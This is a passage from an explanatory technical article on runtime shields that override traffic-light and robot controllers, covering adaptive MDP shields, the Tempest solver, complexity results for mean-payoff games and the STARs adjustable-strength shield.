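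Every 500 simulated seconds, the program also raises each queue cap to the longest queue it has observed since the last update, if that is higher, and computes a new shield. This addresses a weakness of the 2019 shield, which treats a queue of 30 cars the same as one of 5.

### The crossing and the Helsinki network

The first test simulated a single crossing for 6,000 seconds. From 500 seconds on, the road from east to west carried 65% of arriving cars. All caps started at 3, and in one run the cap for the east queue rose to 11. Pranger and colleagues report that the shields cut waiting times by orders of magnitude.

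They tried penalties of 5, 7 and 9 per override. With the higher penalties, the shields did not intervene at first. The behavioural score was the difference between the longest queue on one road and the longest on the other, so with caps of 3 it could not exceed 3, and an override seldom reduced the scores enough to outweigh its penalty. After several updates had raised the caps, the shields began to override the controller, and all three ended with the same waiting times.

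The controller in this test was a fixed cycle that gave each road 20 seconds of green. Because such a cycle cannot respond to queues, the large improvement is weak evidence of how much a shield would help a trained network.

The second test used part of Helsinki's road network and a controller optimised for the network's usual traffic, most of which takes the highway. Between seconds 1,000 and 6,000, the researchers blocked a section of the highway, which sent cars onto smaller roads. They placed shields at six junctions, two on the highway and four on side roads. Waiting times were again orders of magnitude lower than with the unshielded controller.

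The Helsinki experiment tests unexpected traffic better than the 2019 rush-hour experiment, in which the designers gave the busy road a larger penalty in advance. The Helsinki shields started from models of the usual traffic and had to learn about the detour from observation. But the researchers chose the six junctions knowing where the traffic would change.

### Faster solving, weaker guarantee

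Pranger and colleagues timed the 2019 program against their own on the same four-road junction, with a limit of 900 seconds:

| Cap on each queue | 2019 game | MDP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 s | 0.063 s |
| 6 | 14.3 s | 0.079 s |
| 9 | 632 s | 0.158 s |
| 10 | over 900 s | 0.224 s |
| 20 | over 900 s | 3.0 s |
| 30 | over 900 s | 15.5 s |

An adaptive shield depends on this speed. With a cap of 9, the 2019 program takes longer than the 500 seconds between updates to compute a shield.

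An MDP shield loses the guarantee that holds against any controller. It is optimal only if the controller's proposals follow the estimated probabilities and depend only on the current state. Suppose a network that used to alternate sensibly between commands gets stuck on one, like the faulty controller in the 2019 experiments. The shield's table still reflects the old behaviour until the next update, which may be more than eight minutes away. In the meantime, the shield may accept a bad command because its model predicts that a better one will soon follow.

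Unlike the 2019 game, the probabilistic model does not assume worst-case behavior from the controller. Pranger and colleagues also compared the two kinds of shield in simulation and report the same performance for both, but give no figures for the comparison.

### Tempest

Much of the gap in solving times came from the 2019 program rather than the game itself. In *TEMPEST*, Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021) presented an open-source tool that solves the original two-player game. On the 2019 traffic-light example, it was orders of magnitude faster than the earlier program. A designer can therefore keep the guarantee against any controller without the old solving times.

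Tempest uses value iteration, which finds the best moves for a one-step game, uses the result to solve a two-step game, and continues until it can calculate the long-run cost per step. It builds on Storm, an established program for analysing probabilistic models, which also solved the MDPs in the table above. At the time, Tempest's developers knew of no other tool that could solve stochastic mean-payoff games without restrictions on their structure. PRISM-games, the best-known alternative, could solve only those in which one player can steer the game, from any state, into every region where play can remain forever.

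The developers also applied the method beyond traffic, to a simulated warehouse where a robot may find a corridor blocked while other routes are open. A shield that penalises waiting overrides the robot's decision to wait and forces a detour once the penalty becomes too high. The warehouse models had between 5,184 and 186,624 states.

The Tempest paper calls shields that minimise a long-run cost "optimal-shields", to distinguish them from safety shields. For a safety shield, the tool computes each action's highest probability of staying safe for a set number of steps, such as 14. The shield can then block every action whose probability is below 0.9. This relaxes the older requirement of safety under all circumstances, which may be impossible to meet when other robots move unpredictably. Unlike an optimal-shield, such a shield has no penalty for interfering.

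### How hard the game is to solve

Measured solving times do not show how solving time grows in the worst case. The 2019 paper remarked that solving the game is unlikely to be NP-hard, so it is probably not one of the many problems for which computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm. But nobody had found an algorithm that is efficient in every case.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reported the next day. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the computer-science results, lists a group of papers with quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. A quasipolynomial running time, such as n^(log n) for an input of size n, grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

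Some of these papers do not apply to shields, because the shield's game has random moves. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) mentions an OpenAI preprint dated 25 September, which handles mean-payoff games without random moves. A companion preprint extends the result to turn-based stochastic mean-payoff games, which include the shield's game.

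Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*, reached a quasipolynomial bound for the same class with a different method. They study contractions, functions that bring any two points closer together, with distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. Every contraction has exactly one fixed point, a point the function maps to itself. Games lead to such functions when later costs are slightly discounted. The cost of starting in a position is then the cost of the next move plus the discounted cost of the position it leads to, and the fixed point is the list of true costs for all positions.

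Applying the function repeatedly leads to the fixed point, but very slowly if the discount is slight. Soleymani and Farina instead keep a box that is certain to contain the fixed point. In each round, they work out which end of each side they can safely move by repeatedly solving problems with half as many coordinates, then shorten every side by an eighth. Known conversions between types of games extend the result to stochastic mean-payoff games.

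These algorithms matter more for theory than for building shields. For a game with d positions and weights of reasonable bit length, the bound on the running time is about e^(C·(ln d)³) steps for some constant C. With d = 2,592, the size of the 2019 table, (ln d)³ is about 486, so even with C = 1 the bound is around 10²¹¹ steps. The 2019 program solved games of this size in seconds. It is still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

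Dorfman and Zwick themselves prove that, in games without random moves, finding optimal strategies from the value of each position (the best achievable score) is essentially as hard as solving the game from the start. Marcello Mamino had proved a similar result for stochastic games in 2017. A shield's table lists moves, so an algorithm that returned only the values would leave most of the work of computing the shield undone.

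Theory also doesn't fully explain why strategy iteration, the method of the 2019 paper, usually takes few rounds despite its exponential worst case. Krishnendu Chatterjee, a co-author of the 2019 paper, helped to explain this for games without random moves in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026). In their model, an adversary picks the game and a small random disturbance then changes its costs. A variant of strategy iteration then has polynomial expected running time, so slow cases are rare and small changes to the costs usually remove them. But Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo point out that an earlier lower bound for MDPs rules out extending this result to stochastic games, so their explanation doesn't cover the shield's game.

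### STARs: a shield with adjustable strength

In a different line of work, *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs) for rules that can combine safety and liveness, such as "never hit a wall and keep returning to the charging station". The shield shifts the probabilities the controller gives to each action, so the controller must supply these probabilities, as many trained networks do.

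A strategy template replaces a single fixed strategy with three kinds of local instructions:

- Unsafe actions, such as driving into a wall, must never occur.
- Co-live actions may occur only finitely often. If a robot must eventually stay out of a loading bay for good, entering the bay is such an action.
- Live groups are sets of actions that must keep occurring. If the robot returns forever to places where it could turn towards the charging station, it must take such a turn infinitely often.

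An algorithm computes the template from the possible moves alone, so wrong estimates of their probabilities cannot invalidate the template.

At run time, the shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and keeps a counter for each co-live action and each live group. It lowers the probability of a co-live action each time the robot takes it. It raises the probability of a live group each time the robot could have used the group but did not, and resets that group's counter when the robot uses it. The enforcement strength determines how much the counts affect these probabilities, and an operator can change it while the robot is running.

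For example, suppose a controller stays where it is with probability 0.9 and turns towards the charging station with probability 0.1. With an enforcement strength of 0.1, after ten missed chances the shield adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the number for turning, which becomes 1.1. Dividing both numbers by their total of 2 gives probabilities of 0.45 for staying and 0.55 for turning. With a strength of 0.01, the probability of turning would be about 0.18. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a set threshold, so the robot is eventually certain to turn.

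Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded robot satisfies its rule from every state where this is possible. They measure interference with a penalty inspired by the 2019 interference score. At each step, the penalty is proportional to how far the shield has shifted the probabilities. In the example with strength 0.1, the shift after ten missed chances is 0.45. They prove that if the template contains only live groups, a designer can choose settings that make the expected long-run average penalty as small as desired. The theorem excludes templates with unsafe or co-live actions, because a shield must keep suppressing those actions however often the controller proposes them.

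The theorem does not determine how often the robot reaches the charging station at such a setting, and with weak enforcement it may go there very rarely. The 2019 method also requires the designer to choose a weight, but then computes the best balance for that weight.

The experiments measure this trade-off on 383 randomly generated grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. The researchers first trained a robot to collect as much reward per step as possible, then required it to keep visiting a marked region. They compared STARs with a simple alternative that adds randomness to the robot's choices so that it enters the region by chance. Over 100,000 steps, STARs produced far more visits for a similar average reward. Stronger enforcement increased the visits and lowered the reward, especially when the marked region was far from the rewards.

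### How STARs compares with the 2019 shield

Anand and colleagues describe the 2019 paper as closely related work and criticise its shield for having a fixed enforcement parameter, not using a controller's probabilities, and being unable to adapt to a new rule or a changed environment.

All three points are correct, but they are not equally important. The weight λ is fixed once the table exists. The tables are small enough that a city could store several and switch between them, but the optimality theorem would not cover the switching. Ignoring probabilities is partly an advantage, because the 2019 shield works with a controller that outputs only commands. STARs can handle such a controller only after someone adds a little randomness to its choices. The lack of adaptation is the most serious limitation, and the adaptive shields of 2020 only partly removed it. They update the model of the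 traffic, while STARs can also take on new goals during a run by combining templates, or cope with an action that stops working.

Anand and colleagues also inaccurately describe the 2019 method as combining a controller with "an additional liveness objective". The 2019 shield minimises a long-run average, and neither goal implies the other. A robot that visits its charging station at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies the liveness objective, but the share of time it spends there tends to zero. A low average imbalance at a junction does not guarantee that every driver gets a green light. The confusion is understandable because Avni and colleagues promise liveness guarantees in their introduction.

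The two approaches are closer in practice than in theory. Anand and colleagues note that if every state is reachable from every other, a controller that gives each action a positive probability will almost surely keep visiting the marked region without a shield, though very rarely. In that case, their shield improves the frequency of visits, which is a long-run average.

No one has directly tested the 2019 method against that of Anand and colleagues, who write that the tools behind the two closest earlier approaches, including the 2019 one, were not accessible. Tempest computes the same kind of shield as the 2019 program and could have served as a substitute.

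Safety remains the main use of shields, according to Anand and colleagues. They explain that it is practical to compute a safety shield that permits every acceptable action. Such a shield interferes as little as possible by construction, so the designer doesn't have to choose how heavily to weight interference, as they would with a shield for long-run costs.
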